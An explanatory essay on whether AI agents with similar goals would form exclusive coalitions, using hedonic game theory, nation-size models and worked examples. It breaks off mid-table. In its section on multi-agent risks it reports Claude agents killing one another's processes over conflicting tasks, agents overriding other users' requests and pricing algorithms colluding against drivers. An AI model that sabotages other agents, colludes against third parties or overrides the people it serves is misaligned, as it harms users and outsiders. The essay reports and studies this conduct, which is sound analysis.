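# Would goal similarity drive coalitions among diverse AI systems?

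## The question, and four meanings of similar goals

Coalition formation is a topic in multi-agent AI, the study of what happens when several AI systems act in the same setting. Research on it borrows from game theorists, who have analysed coalitions since the 1940s, and from scholars of international relations, who have long studied which states ally with which. If many AI systems had different goals, would each tend to side with those whose goals were close to its own and shut out the rest, or would they settle into an arrangement that leaves room for all of them?

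An *agent* is anything that chooses actions based on the outcomes they lead to, such as a person, a state, a chess program, or a language model that a developer has connected to tools and left to work through a task. A *goal* is what the agent's choices favour. For example, a traveller's AI assistant might have the goal of booking a cheap flight that lands before noon. A *utility function* represents the goal by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent would choose over others. The assistant might assign 10 to a cheap morning flight, 6 to an expensive morning flight and 0 to any flight that lands after noon. Saying that an agent "wants" something is shorthand for this ordering and doesn't imply that the agent has feelings.

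A *coalition* is a set of agents that act together, by agreement or habit, and treat members differently from outsiders. If three of the assistants pool their bookings for a group fare and refuse to add the fourth, they are a coalition. If all four book together, they form the *grand coalition*, which contains every agent. An arrangement is *stable* if it survives once its members have looked at their alternatives. Suppose a party of four pays 80 euros a head, and another airline then offers pairs a fare of 70 euros a head. Any two assistants would gain by leaving, so the grand coalition is unstable. Theorists use several tests of stability, and an arrangement can pass one and fail another. The tests differ in whether one agent or a whole group may leave, and in whose consent the leavers need.

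Textbook treatments of cooperative game theory, which studies groups that can make binding agreements, usually assume that the grand coalition of all players forms and focus on how its members should divide the gains. That assumption is in doubt when the players are AI systems with different goals.

### Exclusive blocs and broad pluralism

An *exclusive bloc* is a coalition of agents with close goals that excludes other agents from its benefits or decisions. *Broad pluralism* is a lasting arrangement in which agents with distant goals all keep a share of resources or influence.

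In a world of exclusive blocs, someone who knew every agent's goals could predict fairly well who works with whom. Members would give one another data, computing time or votes on terms that no outsider could get, and would turn an outsider away even when it offered a good trade. Under broad pluralism, agents with distant goals would regularly make deals, and an agent that lost one decision would still hold its share in the next one. Both patterns would have to continue after the balance of strength shifted, because a truce between equals can look like pluralism until one of them becomes stronger.

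Counting coalitions is a poor way to tell pluralism from its opposite. A grand coalition can run everything for the benefit of most of its members while agents with unusual goals belong in name only, and ten separate blocs that each hold a secure share are closer to pluralism. Agents with similar goals might also cluster for some other reason, such as a common maker. To show that similar goals caused the clustering, an experimenter has to vary the goals and hold everything else fixed. This requires a single definition of "similar goals", a phrase people use in at least four ways.

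### Four things called similarity

In the simplest case, two agents want the same state of the world. If two conservation charities both want a certain marsh to stay undrained, neither minds much which of them protects it, and each gains when the other succeeds.

Two agents may instead each want the same thing for themselves, which makes them rivals. The usual example is Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V, who fought over Milan in the 1520s and 1530s. In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant repeats, as hearsay, a pledge by Francis: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also", meaning Milan. In another version, Charles says that the two of them agree perfectly about Milan, since each wants it. O'Toole (2017), in *Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, could trace that version back only to a London quarterly of 1853, but allowed that earlier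 ones might exist in French or Spanish. The attribution to Francis is older, but it still dates from two and a half centuries after the wars, so quite possibly neither king said it. Kant used the story in an argument about morality. Everybody desires happiness, he argued, but each person desires their own, so "the will of all has not one and the same object".

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, draws the same distinction in modern terms. It calls goals *symmetric* when two agents both want a prize that only one can win, and reserves *identical preferences* for agents that rank every outcome alike, as when a team wins or loses as a whole. The report adds that human teammates rarely meet the stricter standard, since each may also care about who scores, whereas a developer can more easily give two AI agents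 exactly the same goal. That is right, but it depends on how the developer words the goal. Two copies of one model instructed to "get the best price for my user" become rivals, because "my user" refers to a different person for each copy.

Two agents can also decide in the same way while wanting different things. In the extreme case of a chess program playing against itself, the same procedure picks the moves for White and Black, whose goals are exactly opposed. Something similar already happens with language models. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a paper on a simulated society of AI agents, reports a finding from experiments by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that agents built on one model make correlated choices, so a single poor decision tends to repeat across many of them. Some decision theorists hold that this kind of similarity gives agents a reason to cooperate,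 but that reason would not depend on shared goals.

Finally, two agents may share only a label or a maker. A *tag* is a visible mark, such as a colour or a model name, that agents use to sort one another. If a buyer and a seller each hire an agent that runs on the same company's model, the two agents share a tag but push the price in opposite directions. A tag can still indicate similar goals if a developer trains all its models toward the same ends, but nobody can tell from the name alone whether it does.

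### Measuring goal distance

*Goal distance* is how much two agents differ in how they rank or value outcomes, measured on a stated scale. When the outcomes lie along a line, the simplest measure is the gap between the agents' *ideal points*, the outcomes they most prefer. If three agents that control the heating in one building have ideal temperatures of 18, 19 and 24 degrees, the first two are 1 degree apart and the last two are 5 apart. A common assumption is that an agent's utility falls with the distance between the actual temperature and its ideal, in which case the agent at 19 would prefer 18 to 24.

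Many disputes are not about a single measurable quantity like temperature. For those, one can list the possible outcomes, write down each agent's utility for each outcome, and compute the correlation between the two lists of utilities. The correlation runs from +1 (the agents' utilities rise and fall together) to −1 (one agent's gain is always the other's loss). The example here is Milan, with invented numbers and a local duke added as a third party.

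| Outcome | Charles | Francis | The duke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles holds Milan | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Francis holds Milan | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| The duke holds Milan | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Each column averages 5. Subtracting that average leaves (5, −5, 0) for Charles, (−5, 5, 0) for Francis and (1, −5, 4) for the duke. The correlation of two columns is the sum of their row-by-row products divided by the product of their lengths, where a column's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For Charles and Francis the sum is −50 and both lengths are √50, so the correlation is −1. That is the lowest possible value, even though the kings want the same thing when their goals are put into words. For Charles and the duke the sum is 30 and the lengths multiply to about 45.8, so the correlation is 0.65. For Francis and the duke it is −0.65. The goal distance is one minus the correlation, which gives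 2 between the kings, 0.35 between Charles and the duke, and 1.65 between Francis and the duke.

The correlation shows that the duke leans heavily toward Charles, which ideal points would not have shown. If the three outcomes are on a line with the duke's rule in the middle, the duke's ideal point is exactly halfway between those of the kings.

Correlation has weaknesses too. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a hundred leaves it unchanged. That is convenient, because nobody knows how to compare one agent's units with another's, but it also means that a fanatic and an agent with a mild preference can have a correlation of 1. The choice of outcomes matters even more. If we add a fourth outcome, in which fire destroys the city, and both kings value it at −20, the correlation between them jumps from −1 to 0.81, even though they are still at war over the city. If instead each king would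 rather see Milan burn than lose it, and values the fire at 2, the correlation is −0.76. So any claim that two AI systems have close goals needs to come with the set of outcomes used in the comparison, and preferably with some weight for how likely those outcomes are.

### Why the question arises for AI systems

For most of the history of AI, a system worked alone or with copies that one owner controlled. That has changed quickly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) lists products in which agents now share a workspace: Slack channels that hold Claude, Devin and GitHub Copilot, each from a different company, and a food-delivery tool that lets several people's agents fill one group cart. Its experiments ran models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated environments of this everyday kind. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent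 than when one agent served everyone. One problem was that agents overrode other users' requests.

Whether blocs are possible depends partly on who governs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, distinguishes between deployments in which one organisation governs every agent, deployments in which several organisations agree on common rules, and open settings with no central authority. An organisation that governs every agent can break up a bloc it dislikes. Nobody can do that in an open setting, and which blocs form there depends much more on the agents themselves.

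Hammond and colleagues use the agents' goals to classify how such groups go wrong. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to act together. In *conflict*, agents whose goals differ but overlap fail to cooperate; more exactly, conflict is any outcome that the agents could have replaced with one better for some of them and worse for none. *Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want, typically at the expense of a third party. The cases under these headings are hard to explain if coalitions follow directly from similar goals.

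The Foundation's report illustrates miscoordination with a test of two versions of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, one trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones. Both had the goal of clearing a path for an emergency vehicle, but one had learned to pull over to the right and the other to the left. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without the special training. Models that old are weak evidence about current ones, and Hammond and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as systems get better at communicating. Even so, systems can share a goal without sharing a plan for reaching it.

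Their main example of collusion, however, involves parties whose goals conflict. After petrol stations in Germany began to adopt price-setting algorithms in 2017, margins at the adopting stations rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Like Charles and Francis, two stations across the road from each other want the same thing, since each wants the customers for itself. They can still act as a coalition, with drivers as the outsiders who pay the higher margins.

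The most telling case of conflict comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which describes experiments on groups of Claude agents. The researchers started three instances of the same model on separate machines, told each to move the same piece of server software into a different programming language, and watched for four hours how they dealt with one another. None of the agents knew at first that the others existed. According to the technology site Machine, the agents concluded that rivals were interfering on purpose and began killing each other's running processes (Machine (2026), in *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"*). If the fighting kept all three from finishing, it was conflict in the Foundation's sense, since letting any one of them finish would have helped that one without harming the others. The three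 shared a maker, a name and whatever habits of decision come with identical training, but these did not make up for instructions that set them against each other.

This is limited evidence about coalitions, because the three agents had incompatible instructions for the same piece of software. Every pair's goals were equally far apart, so no two agents had a reason to join against the third. Anthropic's broader diagnosis is that agents do well when they can treat one another as tools and struggle when they meet as long-lived peers with their own goals.

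Present agents may also not gather the information they would need to sort themselves by goals. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or firms. Of the 488 scenarios, 374 gave the agents cooperative interests, 56 mixed and 58 competing ones. No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. An agent that accepts what another says about a document would presumably also accept what it says about its goals, and could end up in a coalition with whichever agents described themselves most agreeably.

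That study uses a three-step scale, as does the Foundation's report, where goals are the same, overlapping or completely opposed. Hammond and colleagues place the vast majority of real strategic interactions in the middle category. The difference between Charles's distance from the duke and his distance from a slightly less friendly duke falls entirely within that category, and a theory of coalitions based on goal distance has to work with differences that small.

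## Why agents would group with others whose goals are close

A coalition has to act on some joint goal, and a member loses more by belonging the further that goal lies from what it wants. This is the simplest reason for agents to look for partners with similar goals. Take the three heating agents, with ideal temperatures of 18, 19 and 24 degrees, and suppose the building has two floors. Agents on the same floor share a thermostat, which they set to the average of their ideals. If the agents at 18 and 19 share, they get 18.5 degrees, and each is half a degree from its ideal. If the agent at 19 shares with the agent at 24 instead, they get 21.5, and each is 2.5 degrees off. So the agent at 19 picks the floor with the agent at 18, and it doesn't have to like or trust that agent to do so. (Averaging isn't the only way to settle on a joint goal. In Briman, Shapiro and Talmon's *AI-Generated Compromises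 for Coalition Formation* (2025), agents vote on compromise proposals and approve those closer to their ideal than the status quo.)

Game theorists analyse such choices with *hedonic games*, in which each agent ranks the coalitions it could belong to solely by who is in them. The outcome is a *partition*, which puts each agent in exactly one coalition. A partition is *stable* if no agent would rather move to another coalition while everyone else stays put. This is a demanding test because an agent can leave or join a coalition without anyone's consent.

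In a hedonic game, no coalition can outvote, outbid or attack another, so the model leaves out most of what makes coalitions matter to outsiders. This omission is serious in a forecast, but it helps isolate the effect of similar goals.

### The cost of a bad fit

*Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (de la Haye, Soheil and colleagues, 2026) presents a model close to the heating example. Each agent has a fixed position on a line, such as a runner's pace or a voter's place on the political spectrum, and a cost that depends on its distance from the other members of its coalition. This cost can be the mean of those distances (*average* cost), the largest of them (*maximum* cost), or the share of the other members who are further away than a threshold λ (*cutoff* cost).

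Put five agents at 0, 1, 2, 8 and 9, and allow at most two groups. The obvious split is {0, 1, 2} and {8, 9}. The agent most likely to upset it is the one at 2, which would pay the following:

| Cost function | Staying in {0, 1, 2} | Joining {8, 9} |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5 | (6 + 7) / 2 = 6.5 |
| Maximum | 2 | 7 |
| Cutoff, with λ = 2 | 0 | 1 |

It stays, whichever cost function applies. So does the agent at 8, whose average cost is 1 with the agent at 9 and would be 7 with the others. Only these two agents need checking, because the partition is *sorted*, meaning that each coalition holds an unbroken stretch of the line. In a sorted partition, a member prefers to move to the neighbouring coalition only if the member nearest the border does too. The split is therefore stable. Under the average cost, it is also the only stable one among the 15 ways of dividing these five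 agents into two groups.

The example is typical of agents on a line. *Stability and Segregation in Group Formation* (Milchtaich and Winter, 2001), a paper on people who prefer the company of others like themselves, proved that a stable partition always exists when one number describes each individual and the number of groups is limited. A simple procedure finds one. It starts with the lowest agents alone and everyone else in the last group, which here means {0} and {1, 2, 8, 9}. The agent at 1 is an average of 5.33 from the others in its group and would be only 1 from the agent at 0, so it moves left. The agent at 2 is then an average of 6.5 from the agents at 8 and 9, against 1.5 from those on the left, so it moves too. The agent at 8 would increase its average distance by following, so the procedure stops. It always stops, because agents only move left and none later wants to move back.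 De la Haye and colleagues showed that the same procedure works for the maximum and cutoff measures.

A stable grouping is no longer guaranteed when individuals differ in two dimensions. Milchtaich and Winter represent five individuals as points on a plane, allow two groups, and find that every split leaves someone who would rather switch. This case is probably more relevant to AI systems, whose goals will seldom differ in only one respect. If the heating agents also disagree about fresh air, they may never settle into stable groups, even though each is only trying to be near others like itself.

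Agents on a line can also fail to settle into a stable partition, even though one exists, if they move one at a time without looking ahead. De la Haye and colleagues give an example with twelve agents and two groups, in which four agents switch sides and later switch back. Each of the eight moves lowers the mover's average cost, but all the agents end up where they started. Under the maximum cost, every such sequence of moves eventually ends.

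### Stable groups are not always sorted

A stable partition on a line need not be sorted. Milchtaich and Winter give an example with eight individuals in two groups, {0, 5, 5, 5} and {4, 4, 4, 9}. The individual at 0 is closer to the 4s than to the 5s, but joining the 4s would also mean joining the 9. Its average distance from the others is 5 in its current group and would be 5.25 in the other, so it stays. An individual at 5 has an average distance of 1.67, which would rise to 1.75 if it moved, because it would leave two others at 5. By symmetry, the 4s and the 9 stay too. All eight would be better off if the 0 and the 9 traded places, but neither gains by moving alone.

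The trap depends on what the members care about. In the average-cost model, they dislike each distant companion individually. Milchtaich and Winter proved that every stable partition is sorted if members care instead about the distance between their own position and the average position of the others in their group. In their example, an individual at 5 is 1.67 from the average of its companions but only 0.25 from the other group's average of 5.25, so it switches groups and the original arrangement is not stable.

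The second assumption seems better for coalitions of AI systems. An agent that has joined a coalition to get something done has little reason to mind one member with an unusual goal, as long as the coalition's decisions are close to its own goal. One justification Milchtaich and Winter give for their model is that when a group decides how much to spend on a public good, members near the average are the least dissatisfied. They also prove that if a partition is sorted and stable, no other partition could make everyone better off. So the case for sorting is strongest where coalitions make joint decisions and each member has an equal say.

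If some members' positions count for more than others' in a group's average, there may be no stable partition, even with four agents on a line and two groups. A newcomer also shifts the average toward its own position, especially in a small group, so an agent that takes its own influence into account will tend to prefer small coalitions. When agents do this, Milchtaich and Winter could prove that a stable partition exists only in the case of two groups.

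Their results also assume that agents move one at a time. When several can move together, agents arranged on a line may have no stable partition. One of their examples has six partitions that no individual wants to leave, but in each of them a set of identical individuals would gain by moving to the other group together. People would need some organising to do this. A developer can run a thousand copies of one model with the same instructions, and if the copies all reason the same way, they might move together without any discussion.

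The 2026 paper by De la Haye and colleagues also considers which partition is best for the agents as a whole. For each agent, they take the share of its groupmates that disagree with it, and they look for the partition where these shares have the lowest total. With agents at 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, at most two groups, and a cutoff below 1, so that only agents at the same position agree, the best partition is {1, 1, 3, 3} and {2, 2, 2}. The moderates all agree with each other, and each of the four extremists disagrees with two of its three groupmates, so the total is 2.67. The best sorted partition, {1, 1} and {2, 2, 2, 3, 3}, has a total of 3. The unsorted partition is also stable, since an agent at 1 that joined the moderates would disagree with all of them.

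This coalition of opposite extremes is partly due to the cutoff. An agent at 1 regards an agent at 3 as no worse than an agent at 2, because both are past the cutoff. Under the average cost, the same split would total 5.33, compared with 3 for the sorted split. De la Haye and colleagues conjecture that the best partition under the average cost is always sorted when agents can move freely, but they have not proved it. If each group's size is fixed, putting the extremes together can be best even under the average cost.

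The grouping with the lowest total cost may also be unstable. For example, {1, 1, 1} and {4, 6, 8, 8} have a total of 9.33 under the average cost, the lowest possible with two groups. But the agent at 4 can reduce its cost from 3.33 to 3 by joining the agents at 1, so it moves. This raises the cost of each agent at 1 from 0 to 1, and the total to 10.

The three agents at 1 would turn the newcomer away if they could, but this model doesn't let members refuse anyone. Groups stay separate only because outsiders don't want to join. An exclusive bloc needs control over admission as well as members with close goals. With that control, the three agents would have preserved the better partition.

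### What being alone costs

All of these examples limit the number of groups, and their results depend on that limit. Suppose there is no limit and an agent on its own has a penalty of 0. The agent at 9 then leaves the agent at 8, because its penalty falls from 1 to 0. Every other agent leaves its group for the same reason, and the five end up alone. Milchtaich and Winter introduce a limit because, without one, only groups of identical individuals would form, which they consider a trivial result. They justify the limit by arguing that groups may need separate sites or jurisdictions, which are in short supply.

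A preference for close goals therefore can't keep a coalition together by itself. An agent with only this preference would choose the partners whose goals are closest to its own if it had to have partners, but it would rather have none.

De la Haye and colleagues consider the opposite assumption, that being alone is unbearable, by giving isolated agents an infinite penalty. They observe that the grand coalition, which includes every agent, is then always stable, however far apart its members are, because any agent that left would have nobody to join.

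Between these extremes, the outcome depends on the price of isolation. Suppose that groups are unlimited and an agent alone pays some fixed amount, on the same scale as the average cost. For the agents at 0, 1, 2, 8 and 9:

| Cost of being alone | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Only all five alone |
| Between 1.5 and 6.25 | {0, 1, 2} and {8, 9}, but not the grand coalition |
| Above 6.25 | Both {0, 1, 2} with {8, 9} and the grand coalition |

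The figure of 6.25 is the average loss to the agent at 9, the worst-placed of the five, when all of them are together. The same goals are therefore consistent with total fragmentation, two blocs or a grand coalition. In the last row, the goals don't determine which of two arrangements will prevail, so history or chance would have to. Predicting blocs from goal distance alone implicitly assumes a moderate penalty for isolation, which must come from something other than the goals, such as the benefits of size.

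### When agents want partners unlike themselves

An agent may also leave a coalition because the other members are similar to it. Charles and Francis had similar goals in that each wanted Milan for himself, and neither would have welcomed a third king with the same ambition. *Hedonic diversity games* (Bredereck, Elkind and Igarashi, 2019) introduces a model that can represent both attraction and rivalry between similar agents. In this model, agents are either red or blue, and each cares only about the share of red agents in its coalition. Some may want only their own type, some only the other type, and some a particular mixture.

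If all of them want the highest possible share of their own type in their group, the partition in which everyone is alone is again stable, since an agent by itself is already in a uniform group. The reverse case is the *bakers and millers game*. A baker wants many millers to buy flour from and few other bakers bidding against it, while a miller wants many bakers and few other millers. With equal numbers of each, a partition into pairs of one baker and one miller is stable, even when agents can break away in groups.

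In *The Bakers and Millers Game with Restricted Locations* (Krogmann, Lenzner and Skopalik, 2025), a baker's utility is the number of millers at its location divided by the number of bakers, and a miller's is the inverse. Suppose two towns each have one miller and two bakers. A baker gets 1/2 and would get 1/3 in the other town, while a miller gets 2 and would get 1, so nobody moves. Nobody would move if all six were in one town either, and the payoffs would be the same. Stable outcomes still exist when each baker can reach only certain towns, although some bakers may then have no miller within reach. Every coalition that trades includes both bakers and millers, because the agents most alike compete with each other.

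People loosely use "similar goals" for two cases that lead to opposite predictions. Agents that want the same state of the world should group together, while agents that each want the same scarce thing for themselves should join partners who want something else. Two shopping agents trying to buy the last seat on a flight are an example of the second case, whatever model they run on.

Real populations will contain both kinds of preference, which makes stability harder to achieve. *Individual-Based Stability in Hedonic Diversity Games* (Boehmer and Elkind, 2019) shows that a stable partition may not exist even with only two agents. In its example, a red agent wants to be alone and a blue agent wants company, so the blue agent joins the red one whenever they are apart, and the red one then leaves.

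Bredereck and colleagues give a less obvious example with seven red agents and two blue ones. All nine want a mixed, mostly red group and differ only slightly on how red it should be. Five of them, four red and one blue, prefer a red share of 6/7. They join with a sixth agent, a red who prefers 5/6, and reach 5/6. But the five do better by replacing the sixth with two other reds, which brings them to 6/7. Those two reds prefer 3/4, which they can get by leaving to form a group with the dropped agent and the second blue agent. This leaves the original five at 4/5, so they invite the sixth agent back. However the nine are divided, some of them can leave to form a group they all prefer. So agents with very similar preferences about group composition can go on forming and breaking coalitions indefinitely.

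Much of this instability disappears if an agent may join a coalition only when no existing member would be worse off. The red agent that wants to be alone can then refuse the blue one, and the chase ends. Boehmer and Elkind proved that with two types of agent, there is always a partition in which no agent wants to move to a coalition that would accept it. With three types, there may be none. The rule that makes these populations more stable also makes blocs exclusive, so it may shut some agents out.

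### Language models choosing partners

The most direct reason for an AI system to want a partner unlike itself is that the partner can do something it can't. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, built a hedonic game around this idea and had six language model agents play it, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, all models from 2024. Each agent had scores for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In every round, the agents saw the current groups and a question to answer, each considered whether to stay or switch, and one could move. A run ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds.

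When agents were simply asked for a preference, 41.8% of runs ended in a stable partition. This rose to 73.2% with a structured prompt that took them through skills, gaps, expected performance and coordination costs. On the face of it, mixing different companies' models made coalitions more accurate but less stable. Coalitions from the mixed population answered with an accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.68 to 0.76 when all the agents ran on one company's model. The all-Claude and all-GPT-4 populations were stable more often than the mixed one, at 81.2% and 78.5%.

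This is imperfect evidence about how AI systems choose allies. The agents differed in skill but not in goals. The structured prompt also told them to look for complementary strengths, and removing that step cut stability by 7.8 percentage points, more than removing any other step.

Guo and colleagues' agents formed coalitions averaging 2.1 members, although every agent should have stayed alone under the study's payoff formula. The formula takes the best score among a coalition's members for each of three skills, averages those scores, and subtracts a coordination penalty of 0.15 × n^1.3, where n is the number of members. The members split the result equally. On its own, the stronger GPT-4 agent averages 0.72 on skill and loses 0.15 to the penalty, which leaves 0.57. The best pair available to it averages 0.75 but loses 0.37, which leaves 0.19 for each member.

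The researchers tested stability by asking each agent whether it would rather be elsewhere, and counted the partition as stable if none preferred to switch. A good part of the improvement from the structured prompt seems to be that agents answered more consistently, giving the same answer to a repeated question 86% of the time, up from 64%. Consistency matters because a coalition of agents that keep changing their minds won't last. But the experiment can't show that the agents joined coalitions because they benefited.

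*Not Birds of a Feather* (Wang, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) tests attraction to similar partners more cleanly. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 received a task and chose one of six partners. It was told that they had identical capability, tools and cost and differed only in personality. In 225 trials, the agent had its own personality and one candidate always matched it. The agent chose that candidate 11.1% of the time, less than the 16.7% expected from random choice.

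Part of this is stereotyping by task. Agents with no assigned personality picked the imaginative candidate in every creative task and the conscientious one for most other work, while no agent in either part of the study picked the agreeable one. But agents also tended to choose candidates who complemented them. Agents without a personality chose the conscientious candidate 68.7% of the time, while conscientious agents did so only 28.9% of the time, usually explaining that they already had that side of the work covered. The agents apparently treated personality as a skill, despite the instructions. The study tested one small model choosing from written profiles, and a personality is not a goal, but the result counts against the idea that language models carry over a general human preference for others like themselves.

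The ideal partner shares the agent's goals and has skills the agent lacks. The agent has to choose between close goals and different skills only when the partners with useful skills have distant goals. If the agent at 2 must choose between a partner at 1 with the same skills as its own and a partner at 8 with complementary ones, its average loss is 1 with the first and 6 with the second, so the extra skills have to be worth more than 5 on the same scale.

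Measured gains from variety are modest so far. In *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026), a program assembled teams of three from eleven small open models to answer multiple-choice questions. Teams chosen for both accuracy and complementary errors scored 75.52%, compared with 74.72% for teams chosen for accuracy alone and about 72% for random teams, so most of the gain over random teams came from choosing accurate models.

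Choosing a team only for its variety can greatly reduce its accuracy. In *You're Hired*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) picked teams of four from ten variants of one model and had them revise a shared answer to school mathematics problems. The team with the most varied benchmark results got 12.2% right, while the least varied team got 56.5%. When a router sent each problem to a single member, a team whose members had varied written descriptions scored 63.4%, compared with 26.4% for a team with similar descriptions. The more reliable selection methods considered the candidates' capability as well as their differences.

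An advantage of less than one percentage point would make up for only a very small difference in goals. But a single model could attempt these tasks alone. A partner's skills would matter far more on work that no agent can do without a partner's tools or access.

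## How large a coalition grows and who is left out

Suppose ten AI agents share a server that costs 100 euros a day. An eleventh would cut each agent's bill from 10 euros to 9.09, so the ten have a reason to admit it even if its goals are a little inconvenient. If the ten instead share a contract that pays 100 euros a day and can do all the work themselves, an eleventh would cut each agent's income by the same amount, so they have a reason to refuse even a newcomer that agrees with them about everything.

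Economists have studied the first case in models of the ideal size of a country, and political scientists have studied the second in parliaments, where parties divide a fixed number of ministries.

### When a newcomer lowers everyone's costs

*On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) treats a country as a coalition that pays for one government and lives under one set of policies. A larger country spreads the cost over more people, but its policies suit the people at its edges less well.

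In the model, goals are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. With N coalitions of equal size, each covers a stretch of length 1/N and adopts the goal at its midpoint. Its members are between 0 and 1/(2N) from that midpoint, or 1/(4N) on average. If disagreement costs c per unit of distance, it costs the whole population c/(4N). Each coalition also has a fixed cost k, however many members it has, which adds kN. The total is

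c/(4N) + kN

Adding a coalition lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where the two terms are equal, at N = √(c/4k).

With c = 16 and k = 1, the best number of coalitions is two, at a total cost of 4. A single coalition would cost 5, and three would cost 4.33. If the fixed cost k falls to 0.25, the best number rises to four, at a total cost of 2, even though the agents' goals and their dislike of disagreement haven't changed. If AI agents could run a coalition on a shared document and a little computing time, this model would therefore predict many small coalitions. If they all needed an expensive data centre, it would predict larger coalitions that include agents with much more distant goals.

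The number of coalitions that lasts may differ from the efficient number. Alesina and Spolaore concluded that voting on borders generally produces too many countries. The example with k = 0.25 shows why. Suppose the members of the four coalitions vote on whether to redraw the map into five. Everyone's share of the fixed costs would rise from 1 to 1.25, so an agent gains only if its new coalition's midpoint is closer by more than 0.25/16, or about 0.016. In each of the four coalitions, 54% of members would gain and vote yes. The total cost would still rise from 2 to 2.05, because the minority near the old midpoints would lose more than the majority would gain.

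A vote to go from five to six coalitions would also pass, with 50.5% in favor in each coalition, but six would not last. An agent at the border of a coalition of size s loses cs/2 to disagreement and k/s to its share of the fixed cost. At s = 1/6, a slight increase in size reduces the second loss by more than it raises the first. If a few agents switch sides, their neighbors therefore have a reason to follow, and the larger coalition keeps growing. At s = 1/5, the added disagreement outweighs the reduction in the agent's share of the fixed cost, so agents that switch go back. *Coalitional Stability and Economic Efficiency* (Dahm, 2002) restates the resulting rule that the stable number of coalitions is the largest whole number below √(c/2k). That number is five when k = 0.25 and two when k = 1, where it equals the efficient number. The stable number is certain to exceed the efficient number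 only if c is more than 50 times k.

The excess also depends on the voting rule. If a change needs two-thirds of each coalition, 54% isn't enough and the four coalitions survive. Dahm shows that under this rule, every arrangement within a certain range persists once it exists. In the example, the range is three to five coalitions, so the number depends on history. Dahm also looked for a tendency toward too many coalitions that didn't depend on the voting rules, and found none. Even when any group of agents may leave to form a new coalition, there is always an efficient arrangement that nobody wants to leave.

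### Paying distant members to stay

If a split destroys value, the agents that would lose from it could pay the others to stay. *The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore, 2012) gives an example of such a split with three equal regions, North, Center and South. Suppose a government costs each person 12 when a region is alone and 4 when all three share one, so a union saves everyone 8. Each person in the North and South loses 10 because the union follows the Center's preferences, which are in the middle. They would be better off by 2 if they left, so two-thirds of the voters choose to break up the union, ignoring the 8 that each person in the Center would lose.

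If each person in the Center paid 6.67, and each person in the North and South received 3.33, everyone would be 1.33 better off than under independence. But the Center can stop paying once the North and South have given up the chance to leave. Spolaore's example of a remedy is a 1971 treaty between Italy and Austria, which promised autonomy to the German-speaking province of Bolzano and sent disputes to the International Court of Justice. In a later survey, *The Economic Approach to Political Borders* (2022), Spolaore notes that such payments have been rare. They require someone to measure how much a region dislikes the union's policies, and they sometimes transfer money from poorer regions to richer ones.

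The prediction of too many coalitions depends on how the harm from disagreement grows with distance. The economist David Friedman, in a review of Alesina and Spolaore's later book for the Independent Institute, points out that there can be too few coalitions instead if this harm rises faster than distance. A few members at the edge may then suffer enormously but have too few votes to change anything, so the majority keeps a coalition that ought to split. This might well apply to AI systems, since a coalition's decisions could be worse than useless to an agent with a very unusual goal, and a majority vote would not reflect how badly that agent was affected.

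Friedman also doubts that larger countries provide public goods more cheaply. Defence is the most plausible case, but the book's data show no statistically significant saving per head in larger countries. The data do show a saving for schooling, although schools are mostly run individually. The numbers for countries are therefore a poor guide to how strong the benefits of size would be among AI agents. The shape of the trade-off is more likely to carry over.

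A different assumption about those benefits changes the role of similar goals. Alesina and Spolaore assume that a larger coalition provides the same things for less money per member. Berg and Kim (2016), in *Equilibrium National Border and Its Stability*, assume that it can provide more. In a simplified version, two coalitions each hold half of the line. A member gains b for each unit of its coalition's size and loses c for each unit of distance from its coalition's midpoint. If the border shifts by a small amount d, the growing coalition offers the agent at the new border 2bd more than the shrinking one does, but its midpoint is further away by d, so the agent loses cd. The agent joins the growing coalition if 2b is greater than c, and its neighbours then have a stronger reason to follow.

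Similar goals have the same effect as a low c because they make the distances small. Berg and Kim conclude that too much similarity makes the border between two coalitions unstable, whereas large differences keep it in place. So if several blocs of AI systems had nearly the same goals and each benefited from size, one would probably absorb the others. Blocs can stay separate and stable only if their goals differ enough for agents to give up the benefits of size.

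Those benefits matter less if outsiders can get them through trade. According to Spolaore's survey, lower trade barriers favour small countries, which no longer need a large home market, while military threats favour large ones. Small coalitions of AI agents could likewise manage without growing if they sold one another data and computing time on ordinary terms.

### When a newcomer takes a share of a fixed prize

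William Riker's *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) covers the opposite case, in which the winners take a fixed prize from the losers. Once a coalition has enough votes to win, each new member takes a share without adding to the prize, so Riker's *size principle* predicts coalitions just large enough to win. His derivation also assumes that members can divide the winnings as they like and that everyone is rational and fully informed.

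Take five agents with 100 votes between them, arranged by their goals:

| Position on the goal scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 26 | 4 | 25 | 40 | 5 |

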